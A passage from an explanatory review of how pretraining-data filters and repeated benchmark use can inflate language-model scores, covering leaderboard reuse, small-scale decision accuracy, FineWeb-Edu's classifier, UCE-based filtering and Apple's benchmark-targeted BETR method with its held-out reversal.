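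The Ladder, a simpler method, reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. It allows any number of submissions and any strategy, but its guarantee of accuracy covers only the best score so far, not the score of every model. For 416 models and 10,000 questions, its error bound is around 11 points before constants, which is far too loose to certify a one-point lead.

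The reasoning behind the Ladder's bound is more useful here than the bound itself. Blum and Hardt count every model the analyst could have submitted, given what the leaderboard might have revealed, and apply the ordinary guarantee to all of them at once. The same count works for filters. Suppose a developer goes through 20 rounds, tests four filters in each, and lets only the identity of the winner influence the next round. This developer could have tested any of about 1.5 trillion filters. With that number, the formula gives a margin of 4.0 points for 10,000 questions, compared with 2.0 if all 80 filters had been fixed in advance. Adaptive choice doubles the margin in this example, but the result is still well below the √(k/n) of the attack.

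### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost a decade, and many expected the scores to be inflated. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

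Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy on new test images into three parts: the effect of adapting models to the old test items, a difference between the two populations of images, and sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error was at most about a point. To separate the other two, they compared many models. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 on CIFAR-10, where the best models were already close to 100% on the old test). Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely cause.

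*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress against a public ranking throughout, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. These competitions are a cleaner test of overfitting than ImageNet because, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out, the final test items came from the same population as the public ones.

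Blum and Hardt had already suggested that reuse might do so little harm because people who use a test only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best are more or less running the Ladder by hand. Later work on tuning a model's settings is somewhat less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports some overtuning, meaning harm from searching too hard on the validation score, in about 40% of runs.

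A small lead is still weak evidence that one entry is better than another. In one Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry with the next nine on the private data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only two of the nine differed significantly from the top entry.

### Why choosing data may be different

Developers can probably reuse DCLM Core as freely as ImageNet without fitting individual questions, because choosing among a few hundred filters passes on too little information for that. Reuse may still cause other kinds of error.

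However, the models in the ImageNet study differed in architecture and training method but were mostly trained on the same images, which came from the same kind of source as the test images. The new test was harder for all of them in much the same way, and their ranking held. Models trained on differently filtered text don't share training data in this way. One may have been trained on far more how-to prose than another, and a small change in the style of the questions could then help one and hurt the other.

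A new test set built the same way as the old one would also fail to reveal the problem. Suppose a filter raises HellaSwag scores by keeping more pages written like WikiHow. If someone collected 10,000 new HellaSwag questions from WikiHow, a model trained on the filtered data would do just as well on them. This replication would show no adaptation to the old questions in Recht and colleagues' sense. Yet the gain might disappear on a test of common sense from another source. The statistical guarantees have the same limitation, because they cover only new questions from the same population, and a filter can be fitted to that population.

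Leaked questions are a further difference. Changing a model's architecture can't add test items to its training data, but changing the filter can.

This argument gives a reason to doubt that the reassurance carries over, but it isn't evidence that the reassurance fails. Checking whether it carries over would require models trained on different corpora and scored on both old and new tests.

### How often a small run picks the right corpus

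DataDecide comes closest to a systematic check on small-scale filter experiments. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Below the largest size, they stopped most of the repeat runs early. The corpora included DataComp-LM's, FineWeb-Edu and several versions filtered with different classifiers and thresholds. Full runs used 100 tokens per parameter, five times DataComp-LM's "1x" ratio.

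The study measured decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs in which the small model trained on the better corpus also scored higher. The better corpus was the one whose one-billion-parameter models scored higher, averaged over three seeds and ten question-answering benchmarks. Models of 150 million parameters got about 80% of pairs right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means about 60 pairs were ranked in the wrong order. Since many pairs include an obviously weak corpus, the errors are presumably concentrated among corpora of similar quality, where a developer most needs help. Decision accuracy also measures only pairwise comparisons, so the chance of finding the best of the 25 corpora can differ from 80%.

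Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the results of models of several sizes and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora using models of a single size.

### Which benchmarks give a usable signal

The average hides large differences between benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues compared 30 benchmarks using 465 models, including DataDecide's. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the mean score, and its noise as the standard deviation of scores over the last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. Neither predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of its variation between benchmarks. They chose this measure of signal from more than 20 because it predicted best, so the 63% may be slightly inflated,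 but the closest alternatives did almost as well.

The table shows decision accuracy, in percent, when models of 150 million parameters are used to predict the order at one billion parameters. The middle column uses the benchmark's usual score. The last column uses bits per byte, which measures how improbable the text of the correct answer is under the model.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
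|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0 | 76.7 |

At this size, the usual scores on SocialIQA and GSM8K are little better than chance for choosing between filters, so including them in a selection suite mostly adds noise. Which benchmarks are useful changes as models grow. HellaSwag's signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 40 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 8 at 32 billion, while a 500-question mathematics test that is nearly useless at 1.5 billion becomes informative at 7 billion.

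Some changes improve decision accuracy with less compute than training more models. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints, at both sizes, raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points. Some of the noisy subjects may be bad tests. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

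The last column, where the improvement looks biggest, ranks the models at both sizes by bits per byte. It therefore shows how well a small model's bits per byte predict a larger model's bits per byte, not how well they predict the number of questions the larger model will get right. On two mathematics benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues found that a small model's probabilities predicted the larger model's probabilities well but hardly predicted the larger model's accuracy at all.

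Magnusson and colleagues also added together the probabilities that a small model gives to all the answer options, right and wrong. At most small sizes, this total predicted which corpus would lead to higher accuracy at one billion parameters at least as well as the small model's accuracy did, even though the total doesn't depend on which answer is correct. They suggest that it may reflect how much text about the test's subject the model was trained on. Such text can teach real knowledge, so this result doesn't show that the gains were specific to the tests. But even a measure with very little noise can favor a corpus because it resembles the test.

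## How a filter gathers text that resembles the tests

A filter can raise a benchmark score without letting a single test question into the corpus. It only has to change how much practice the model gets at what the benchmark asks. Suppose one genre makes up 2% of a crawl, and half its pages pass a filter that keeps 10% of all pages. Its share of the filtered corpus is then

share after = share before × pass rate / keep rate = 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.10.

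For the same number of training tokens, a model now trains on five times as much text from that genre. If every page in the genre passed the filter, it would train on ten times as much.

### Topic, format and vocabulary

An encyclopedia article on hormones shares a topic with the earlier question about which organ secretes insulin. A football quiz has the same format, a short question with a choice of answers. A drug company's press release may use the same vocabulary, such as "pancreas" and "insulin", without explaining what the pancreas does.

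The model learns a fact from the article that is useful wherever the fact comes up. It learns from the quiz to follow a question with a short answer, which helps with other quizzes and probably with some of what users ask, but hardly with summarizing a report. Vocabulary matters because of how evaluators score small models. On many multiple-choice tests, they compute the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer and take the most probable one. If the words of the right answer were rare in the training data, the model may rank it below a wrong answer in plainer words, even if the data included the fact.

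Revision notes on hormones share a test's topic, format and words at once, so a filter that selects for one of these usually brings in the others. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled web pages separately by topic and by format. They fitted mixtures of these categories to MMLU and HellaSwag, and found evidence that quality filters implicitly favor some topics.

### What FineWeb-Edu counts as educational

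FineWeb-Edu's preferences are easier to inspect, because its developers wrote them down. They asked Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, to judge whether a web page would be useful for teaching from primary school to grade school. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint the prompt, which builds the score one point at a time:

- One point for some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements.
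- A second for material that touches on education but is superficial or badly organized.
- A third for a coherent page that introduces key concepts from school curricula.
- A fourth for something like a textbook chapter or tutorial, with exercises and solutions.
- A fifth for a page perfectly suited to teaching at this level.

To reach the usual pass mark of 3, a page has to cover something that schools teach, as ARC and much of MMLU do. Exercises with solutions, which resemble test questions in format, also help a page earn the fourth point. A developer who set out to collect practice material for ARC might have written much the same prompt, although this one mentions no benchmark and teaching material is sensible to want in a corpus.

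The small model that learned to reproduce these ratings has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens, so it presumably judges a long page by a fraction of its text. To see which subjects it rates highly, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used another classifier to sort web pages into 26 domains and scored 20,000 pages from each. Science pages scored among the highest. At a pass mark of 3 or 4, some domains were clearly overrepresented among the pages that passed.

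Their Wikipedia-style rewrites, described earlier, were meant to change a text's format but not its topic, to test whether format affects the score. On average, the rewrites scored higher than the originals in all 26 domains. A customer's review of a chocolate-flavored tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewriting model gave it a heading and put it in the third person. The score of a lesson plan on binary code, which was already written for teachers, barely changed (4.17 to 4.15). For FineWeb-Edu's own classifier, the share of reversed decisions is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its body.

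Some of the increase may be justified, since the prompt asks for coherent writing and a rewrite can make a messy page more coherent. To check, the researchers had master's students on a language-processing course rate 100 documents by the same criteria, with three students rating each document. Their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. Some of the overscoring therefore seems to come from the Llama model, whose ratings the small classifier learned from. The 0.77 probably overstates the gap for ordinary pages, though, because the researchers picked the documents whose scores changed most under rewriting.

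Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no language models, so their audit doesn't show how much subject or style contributes to a benchmark score.

### Word frequencies and the ranking of corpora

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did train models, and they measured resemblance in about the simplest way possible, by counting words. Let Q(w) be the share of a benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) the share in the corpus. Their measure, unigram cross-entropy (UCE), is

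UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. A word that makes up one in 4,000 words of the corpus costs about 12 bits, and one that makes up one in 32,000 costs about 15. UCE is the average cost of the benchmark's words, so a low value means that the corpus often uses the words that the benchmark uses. The measure ignores word order completely.

They trained models of three sizes from scratch, with the same recipe, on samples of FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM's corpus and C4, an older web corpus. A fourth corpus, OpenWebText, was large enough only for the smallest models. The table gives accuracy in percent, with UCE in brackets, for models of 3.36 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens.

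| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DataComp-LM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 73.7 (11.19) | 70.2 (11.55) | 60.8 (11.65) |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.8 (11.08) | 34.8 (11.38) | 26.8 (11.47) |
| MMLU | 25.2 (11.36) | 24.6 (11.41) | 23.8 (11.52) |
| HellaSwag | 46.6 (11.21) | 48.5 (11.06) | 49.0 (11.04) |
| PIQA | 75.1 (11.62) | 75.9 (11.49) | 76.3 (11.39) |
| SWAG | 49.4 (11.41) | 52.8 (11.10) | 50.9 (11.24) |

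FineWeb-Edu beats C4 by about 12 points on both ARC tests but loses to it on HellaSwag, PIQA and SWAG, so it isn't uniformly better. The MMLU scores are all close to guessing, so they don't show whether FineWeb-Edu helps there. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, because the three corpora differ in much besides their filters.

In every row the corpus with the lowest UCE has the highest accuracy, and the other two follow in order. This held for all nine benchmarks on which Kim and colleagues compared UCE with other measures of overlap. Three corpora can be ranked in six orders, so a random ranking would be right for about one benchmark in six. But the nine benchmarks produced only three different orders, so the result is weaker evidence than nine independent successes. Two-word sequences, perplexity under a small model trained on the benchmark, and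 a simple similarity score each ranked the corpora correctly on seven of the nine.

All the corpora contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, so they differed in how often they used those words. UCE can't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of topic, because a corpus that often uses the words of school science also contains a lot of school science. It also fails where word order matters. On a grammar test called BLiMP, DataComp-LM's corpus had the lowest UCE, but its model scored 61%, compared with about 80% for each of the other two.

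### A filter aimed at seven tests

Finished corpora differ in too many uncontrolled ways, so Kim and colleagues also built a filter that changes word frequencies within one corpus. The filter calculates what the corpus's UCE would be without each document, then discards the documents that raise UCE the most. They present it as an experimental probe, not a filter for general use.

The target was the pooled text of seven tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SciQ (science questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science), PIQA and SWAG. Kim and colleagues trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens at each keep rate, usually with three seeds. They also tested the models on four tasks outside the target. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

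| Keep rate | DataComp-LM, seven target tests | DataComp-LM, four others | FineWeb-Edu, seven target tests | FineWeb-Edu, four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.9 | 46.6 | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| 80% | 61.0 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 43.3 |
| 60% | 61.9 | 47.3 | 61.3 | 43.8 |
| 40% | 62.2 | 46.3 | 61.7 | 43.2 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 46.2 | 61.9 | 43.4 |

Accuracy on the target tests rises each time the filter gets stricter, while the average on the other four goes up and down without a clear trend. On DataComp-LM's corpus, accuracy on the target tests changes almost linearly with UCE, by about 14 percentage points per bit. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filter mainly improves accuracy on the tests they aimed it at.

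The four other tasks are a weak control, however. One is CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and every model in the study scored about 20% on it, the same as guessing. Another is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which scores varied by several points between seeds. The steadiest of the four is LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. There the filter helped in every comparison at a 20% keep rate:

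| Corpus and model size | Gain on the seven target tests | Gain on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM, 1.34B | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| DataComp-LM, 3.33B | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34B | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33B | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Only one task outside the target could show a gain clearly, and it gained about as much as the target did. The filter may have removed text that hurt performance on all tasks, or its target may have favored storytelling, because HellaSwag and SWAG, which both describe events, supply 84% of the target's words.

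A second experiment is more informative because it changes only the filter's target. Kim and colleagues used the same filter and 20% keep rate, but targeted three of the outside tasks (BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA), and trained models with 3.33 billion parameters. On FineWeb-Edu, changing the target replaced 55% of the documents the filter kept. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with random selection.

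| Corpus | Target of the filter | On the seven tests | On the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | Seven tests | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| DataComp-LM | Three tasks | −1.7 | +1.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Seven tests | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Three tasks | −1.7 | +1.9 |

On the seven tests, filtering helps or hurts depending on the choice of target. If the filter only removed junk, any target would have helped. On the three tasks, either target gives most of the benefit, which looks more like a general improvement. The filter therefore seems to produce both general gains and gains specific to the target, in proportions that depend on the tests used.

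UCE doesn't fully account for the size of the gains either. A version of the filter that used three-word sequences lowered UCE only two-thirds as much as the word-count version, but the resulting models had the same accuracy on the seven tests, 62.39%. Each version was run only once.

A larger trial used an unreleased model of 30 billion parameters partway through its training. Continuing on 2 trillion tokens of the developers' usual mixture raised its MMLU score from 71.2% to 75.6%. Continuing instead on 200 billion tokens, with the web portion replaced by a UCE-filtered subset, raised it to 74.3%. Kim and colleagues report no run on 200 billion tokens with an unfiltered web portion, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The first tenth of a training stage may bring most of its gain even without filtering.

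### Was it leaked questions?

Test questions in the corpus would both lower UCE and raise accuracy, so contamination could have produced the whole pattern. Kim and colleagues checked for contamination by searching for any run of 13 words that a benchmark item shared with a training document. They sampled up to a million documents per corpus and found that fewer than 0.3% of items matched for nine of the twelve benchmarks. The exceptions were BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, which all matched most often in FineWeb-Edu.

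They then removed the overlap in two ways. First, they kept the same models and dropped every test item that matched, which was 161 of 36,934 for DataComp-LM's corpus. At the smaller model size, the filter's lead over random selection went from 4.13 to 4.16 points. Second, they deleted every matching document from the full corpus of 630 million (0.13% of them), reran the filter on the rest and trained new models. The lead was then 3.40 points, but the drop of 0.7 comes from one seed and is within ordinary variation between runs.

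They also rebuilt the target using only the benchmarks' training questions, and the UCE values hardly changed. The filter had been matching the general wording that the benchmarks' training and test questions share.

This is good evidence that verbatim leaks did not cause the filter's gain, but a search for 13-word matches misses reworded questions. In the comparison between whole corpora, Kim and colleagues say they can't rule out that leaks contributed to the scores on SciQ and MMLU, where FineWeb-Edu had both the most matches and the highest score.

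### Removing noise or imitating good text

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada and colleagues offer a rival explanation of why classifiers work. They argue that a classifier helps by removing bad text, and that the text it keeps need not look much like the positive examples.

The argument starts from the ratio r(x) = p_good(x) / p_crawl(x), on which the classifier's score depends. A filter with keep rate k retains the documents whose ratio is at least some threshold τ. The filtered corpus then has the distribution

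p_filtered(x) = p_crawl(x) / k if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The documents that survive the filter keep the same proportions relative to each other as they had on the web. The positive examples only determine where the cut falls. If some of the positive examples read like ordinary web pages, their ratio is low, and the filter discards the crawl pages that resemble them. A model trained on the filtered text will be bad at predicting those examples.

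To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of positive examples, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, models became steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. Average prediction across the ten groups first improved and then worsened, which explains how accuracy on ARC-Easy could rise while prediction of the positive examples got worse.

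They also report that training on filtered web text can beat training on the positive examples directly, even when there are enough positive examples to train on. This is evidence against seeing filtering as just a cheap substitute for good text, because if likeness to the positive examples were what mattered, training on the examples themselves should work better.

But the finding counts only against likeness to the positive examples, which is different from likeness to the tests. Filtered web text could resemble ARC-Easy more closely than the positive examples do, and several of the paper's results suggest that something like this happens. The researchers used the embeddings the classifier works on to measure how far each of the ten KnowledgePile groups was from ARC-Easy's questions, and this distance correlated well with performance on ARC-Easy. Different sets of positive examples also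 favored different benchmarks, and none was best on every task.

A comparison with importance sampling, another selection method, also suggests that matching the positive examples closely improves benchmark results when those examples are the benchmark's questions. Importance sampling is designed to draw a sample of the crawl that matches the positive examples as a whole, without the classifier's cutoff. When the positive examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, the models trained on importance-sampled text predicted those examples better than the classifier's models did, but scored worse on the benchmark. When the positive examples were ARC-Easy questions, the importance-sampling models did better on both.

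Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of data quality. If a clean dataset is really of higher quality than a dirty one, a model trained on the clean data should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. This can happen because noise makes training less efficient. When they created noise by scrambling the order of the tokens in some documents, the cleaner mixtures mostly passed the test. Data selected by a classifier failed, although it should have passed if the classifier had mainly been removing noise of this sort. They conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject.

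Real web junk isn't scrambled text, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A filter that works without example texts gives better support for the noise explanation. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) look up how common each token of a document is in the whole corpus. They compute the average of the logarithms of these frequencies and the standard deviation of the frequencies, then discard documents if either value is far from the median. The outliers include pages of mostly line breaks, pages in a language that is rare in the corpus, and lists of nouns with no sentences around them.

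Seo and colleagues report that this gave the highest average over 20 benchmarks among the methods they compared, ahead of perplexity filtering. The filter was given no information about school subjects or quiz layouts. Its success suggests that a good part of the benefit of filtering can come from removing obvious rubbish. But removing rubbish such as noun lists also makes a corpus more like the benchmarks, because they consist of well-formed sentences.

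The keep-rate results of Kim and colleagues don't show whether the filter helps by removing junk or by selecting text that resembles the tests. On DataComp-LM's corpus, discarding the worst fifth of the documents produced 2.1 of the 3.6 points that the filter eventually gained, as you would expect if those documents were junk. But the same step also accounted for about half of the total fall in UCE, so you would expect a large gain from resemblance too.

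The change of target is the hardest result to explain as noise removal, while Seo and colleagues' filter and the gain on LAMBADA are the hardest to explain as resemblance to the tests. Both mechanisms are probably at work, and their relative importance may depend on how strict the filter is. A loose filter has plenty of junk to remove, but once the junk is gone, a stricter filter can only choose between kinds of readable text. A developer could test this by cleaning a corpus with a filter that has no target, then applying a quality classifier to what is left. Any further gain would owe less to removing junk, and the developer could check whether it extends to tests unlike those in the selection suite.

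## Selecting text to match benchmarks on purpose

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark-targeted filter to study resemblance, not for general use. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues at Apple proposed a similar idea as a practical method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They argue that developers who revise a filter until its benchmark scores improve are already targeting those benchmarks indirectly. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), does this openly by searching a crawl for pages that resemble benchmark questions.

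The test-specific gain is easier to study when everyone can see which tests the filter targeted. Mizrahi and colleagues used two non-overlapping sets of benchmarks. BETR Core has ten: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, MMLU, PIQA, SciQ, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TriviaQA and WebQuestions (both factual questions). BETR Noncore has 39, including tests of reading comprehension, arithmetic and logic.

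### The algorithm

To aim a filter at BETR Core, Mizrahi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take the same number of questions from each benchmark's training set, over 14,000 in all, and join each question to its answer to make a short document. The test questions stay out. (LAMBADA has only a test set, so they use a third of it as the target and test on the rest.)
2. They draw 10 million pages at random from the crawl, less than 0.1% of it, and turn both the pages and the questions into embeddings.
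3. For each question, they rank the 10 million pages by similarity.
4. They give each page a score that depends only on its best rank for any question.
5. They train a fastText classifier to tell the top 10% of these pages from the rest, apply it to the whole crawl, and keep the highest-scoring pages until they have 10% of the tokens.

If r_ij is the rank that question i gives to page j, and v is a function that is larger for better ranks, the score is

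S_j = max_i v(r_ij).

Suppose a recipe page ranks 40th for the HellaSwag question about pancakes and six millionth for the MMLU question about insulin. Its score depends only on its best rank, 40th. To reach the top 10% overall, a page must rank in roughly the top 200 of 10 million pages (0.002%) for at least one question. With 200 places for each of 14,000 questions, there are 2.8 million places for one million selected pages, so the average selected page ranks in the top 200 for about three questions.

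On a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, scoring pages by their best rank gave a BETR Core average of 62.2, while a score that rewarded pages for being fairly close to many questions gave 58.2. Replacing the individual questions with one average point for each benchmark gave 59.5, and a single average point for all ten gave 58.3. The unfiltered crawl gave 56.0. Pages that help with one test are apparently often different from pages that help with another, so a filter that looks for pages close to the average of the tests misses both.

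The classifier in the last step also differs from the standard recipe in that its positive examples are web pages that resemble benchmark questions, not the questions themselves. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the questions directly from web text, it was right 99.5% of the time, but a language model trained on the pages it selected scored 59.7. The BETR classifier was right about 76% of the time, and its model scored 62.3. They suggest that the harder task makes the classifier learn more useful features. A classifier that can recognize benchmark questions by their layout can do the easier task without learning which ordinary pages would help a model answer them.

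*OPUS* (2026) describes a method that uses the same kind of score. The method rates each page by its similarity to the closest benchmark sample, collects the best matches into a set of 30 million tokens, and uses this set to guide the choice of training text while the model trains.

### How much computing it saves

Mizrahi and colleagues tried BETR on two crawls. DCLM-RefinedWeb is a pool of 24 trillion tokens that DataComp-LM cleaned using rules. Nemotron-CC (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) has 4.4 trillion tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages. About half a trillion of the machine-written tokens are questions with answers, some multiple-choice.

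They compared BETR with DataComp-LM's classifier on both crawls and, on Nemotron-CC, with Nvidia's own high-quality subset. Nvidia also used benchmark scores to select its subset. Su and colleagues scored pages with three classifiers, sorted them into 20 groups, and continued training a partly trained model on each group. They then sorted the groups into five quality levels by the model's average score on nine tasks.

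To express the gains as savings in computing, Mizrahi and colleagues trained 53 models on each dataset, from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. For each benchmark they fitted the curve

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L measures how improbable the correct answers are under a model with N parameters and D training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A second curve converts L to accuracy. From these they calculated how much computing each dataset needs to reach a given accuracy, with the best balance of model size and training length. The compute multiplier is the baseline's requirement divided by the new method's, averaged over a range of accuracies.

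On DCLM-RefinedWeb, models trained on text chosen by the filter aimed at BETR Core needed about 55% as much compute to reach the same BETR Core average as models trained on text chosen by DataComp-LM's classifier, a compute multiplier of 1.8. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier was 2.5 over DataComp-LM's classifier and 2.8 over Nvidia's subset. Compared with unfiltered text, it was 4.7 on both crawls.

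Results vary widely across the individual tests behind the averages. The table gives multipliers relative to training on DCLM-RefinedWeb with no filter. A value below 1 means that filtering made training less efficient.

| Benchmark | DataComp-LM's filter | BETR aimed at Noncore | BETR aimed at Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| MMLU (scored on the text of the answers) | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
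| TriviaQA | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| BETR Core average | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

ARC-Easy scores improve with all three filters, as you would expect if they all select text that teaches school science. PIQA scores improve only with the filter that targeted PIQA, and the filter that targeted BETR Noncore doubled the computing needed to reach the same PIQA score. HellaSwag follows a similar pattern. A large gain that appears only when a filter targets a particular test suggests that the gain may be specific to that test, although it could also mean that the other filters discard text containing useful everyday knowledge.

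### Aiming at one benchmark at a time

Mizrahi and colleagues also built ten filters, each aimed at a single BETR Core benchmark, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens selected by each filter. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models in percent, with the average over all ten benchmarks in the last column.

| Target | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average |
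|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 72.3 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 63.2 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| LAMBADA | 63.7 | 53.1 | 75.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

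A model trained on text selected to match HellaSwag scores 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, which is close to guessing. One trained on text selected to match MMLU scores 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag. A developer choosing between these two filters by benchmark score would effectively make the decision when choosing the test, before training any model.

Compared with no filtering, selecting text to match MMLU lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.3 points, while ten repeated runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of only 0.18 on that benchmark. Selecting for HellaSwag cut TriviaQA accuracy by more than half. Eight of the ten single-benchmark filters lowered the LAMBADA score, by between 3 and 13 points, and five of the ten lowered the average score. Selecting text to match one benchmark can therefore damage other abilities, at least when the filter keeps 10% of the data.

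Selecting text to match one benchmark can also raise scores on others. Targeting ARC-Easy helps with ARC-Challenge, SciQ and MMLU, and targeting WinoGrande gives the highest LAMBADA score, 75.7. These gains suggest that the filters find text that teaches skills useful beyond one test, but the gains could also come from sources and styles the benchmarks share.

At this scale, models trained on text chosen by DataComp-LM's filter scored 52.8 on MMLU, and those trained on text selected to match MMLU alone scored 53.0. The difference is well within the standard deviation of 1.1 between runs. DataComp-LM used no MMLU questions to build its classifier, yet targeting MMLU directly gave no measurable improvement. Either DataComp-LM's filter had already found most of the text in the crawl that helps with MMLU, or similarity to MMLU questions is a poor way to find the rest.

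### The reversal on other tasks

The largest comparison used 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about 6 × 10²² operations. Mizrahi and colleagues tested every model on both sets of benchmarks.

| Crawl | Filter | BETR Core | BETR Noncore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | DataComp-LM's | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
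| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | None | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia's high-quality subset | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | DataComp-LM's | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at Noncore | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at Core | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On both crawls, the filter aimed at BETR Core ranks first on BETR Core but third on BETR Noncore. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law. They think the ten benchmarks stop being good proxies for general capability once a developer optimizes for them directly, even though they cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding.

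The comparison behind this reading favors two of the filters. Mizrahi and colleagues took the 39 Noncore benchmarks from DataComp-LM's test suite, leaving out any that overlapped with BETR Core. Li and colleagues had used DCLM Core to choose DataComp-LM's classifier and reported DCLM Extended scores throughout, so the BETR Noncore tasks are held out only for the filter aimed at BETR Core, not for DataComp-LM's filter.

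Mizrahi and colleagues built the filter aimed at BETR Noncore from every available Noncore example, without separating training questions from test questions. They justify this with a check on BETR Core, where aiming at the test questions gave a score of 62.4 and aiming at the training questions gave 62.3. But they had removed text that overlapped with the BETR Core tests from DCLM-RefinedWeb, and they didn't do this for BETR Noncore. If the crawl contains a copy of a Noncore test question, a search for pages similar to that question will rank the copy very highly. The check on Core doesn't cover this case, so the Noncore score of 46.4 may be slightly too high.

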